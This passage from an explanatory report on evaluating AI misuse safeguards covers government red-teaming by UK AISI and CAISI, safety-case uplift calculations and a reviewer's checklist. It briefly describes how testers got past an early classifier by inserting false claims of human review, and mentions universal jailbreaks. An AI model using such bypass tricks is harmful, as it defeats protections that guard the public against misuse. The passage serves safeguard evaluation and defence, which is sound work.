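| Zero-knowledge proof | That a specific model did the calculation | Heavy extra computation | Impractical for most large models |

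None of these methods shows that the gate's decision was right. Attestation confirms only that the gate ran as designed, and a gate with a badly chosen threshold will still miss the same harmful requests every time.

### What government testers could examine

The most thorough outside tests have come from government institutes with access that ordinary customers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI published a similar account on the same day.

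| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Early classifier versions | Prototypes |
| Less protected models | A range from no safeguards to all of them | Versions with some guardrails removed |
| Internal signals | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the safety monitors |
| Documents | Architecture, known weaknesses and detailed content rules | Internal rules on biological misuse |

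The OpenAI column covers UK AISI's work on biological misuse, which began in May 2025. OpenAI switched off account bans and let the testers disable individual safeguards so they could find which part had failed. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated methods and set off many flags.

At Anthropic, the testers found they could get past an early classifier by adding false notes to the text, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed it. They also built a universal jailbreak, which led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than only block that method.

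This access makes the tests harder on the gate than a real attack in most respects. An ordinary attacker, who has no classifier scores and can be banned, may not be able to reproduce a failure found this way. If testers find no failures even with these advantages, that is strong evidence that the gate is robust. Franco's tests used only the access any API customer has, so they show what an outsider can do but not which component failed.

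The public usually learns the results of outside tests from the company. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement doesn't describe CAISI's attacks or how many it tried. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* covers a report that UK AISI itself published in December 2025. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though universal jailbreaks were taking longer to find.

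Developers also give outside testers access voluntarily. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), although it had let the institute test the earlier Mythos 5 (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Access to Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, would have helped the institute measure what Fable's gate adds.

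### From test results to a decision

A company needs more than a list of failed attacks to decide whether it can release a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties either collect some of the evidence or assess it.

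A safety case turns that evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through one for a hypothetical company. Red-teamers first estimate how much longer an attack takes because of the safeguards. The company then uses this estimate in an "uplift model", which estimates the harm people would cause without the AI assistant and with the protected assistant available, then subtracts the first figure from the second.

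Suppose 100 people a year attempt some attack, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI, so one succeeds on average. An unprotected assistant would raise each person's chance to 5%. The safeguards take so long to defeat that 90 people give up on the assistant and have a 1% chance, while ten persist and have a 5% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 a year, which is 0.4 more than without the assistant.

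If a gate has a fallback model, the estimate also needs to include how much that model helps those who give up, because they can still use it. If it raises their chance of success to 2%, the total becomes 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and the system adds 1.3 attacks a year instead of 0.4. In this example, most of the added risk comes from requests that the gate handled correctly, so a reviewer who tested only the gate would miss it.

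These inputs are hard to estimate, especially how many people would give up. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore recommends continuing to measure risk after release, for example through a bounty programme for jailbreaks. If the time attackers need falls from 200 hours to 20, the company can recalculate the risk and strengthen the gate or restrict access.

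### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask the developer for:

1. The written rules for what the gate should flag, with borderline examples and the date of the last change.
2. The number of misses and false alarms, and the number of trials behind them, for each subject, language and length of input. The test requests should not have influenced training or the choice of threshold.
3. An account of who labelled the test, whether they could see the gate's scores, how often they disagreed, and which models helped.
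4. Version numbers for the gate, the threshold and both models, with confirmation that the tested versions are the ones in use.
5. Reports from adaptive attackers that give their hours, attempts, flags and access, and whether account bans were active.
6. Results for the same attacks on the base model alone, the second model alone and the whole system.
7. A list of every route to the base model, including retries, subagents, uploaded files and resellers, with a test showing that the gate runs on each.
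8. A sample of logs that record the gate's score, its decision, the moment of any switch and the model that wrote each part of the answer.
9. Evidence of the models' identity that doesn't depend only on the company's label, or a plain statement that none exists.
10. The level of risk that the company decided to accept before it had the test results, and the calculation that connects the results to it.
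11. The events that trigger a retest, such as a new model version, a policy change or a reported jailbreak.
12. The names of the outside testers, who paid them, and whether they could publish their findings without the company's approval.
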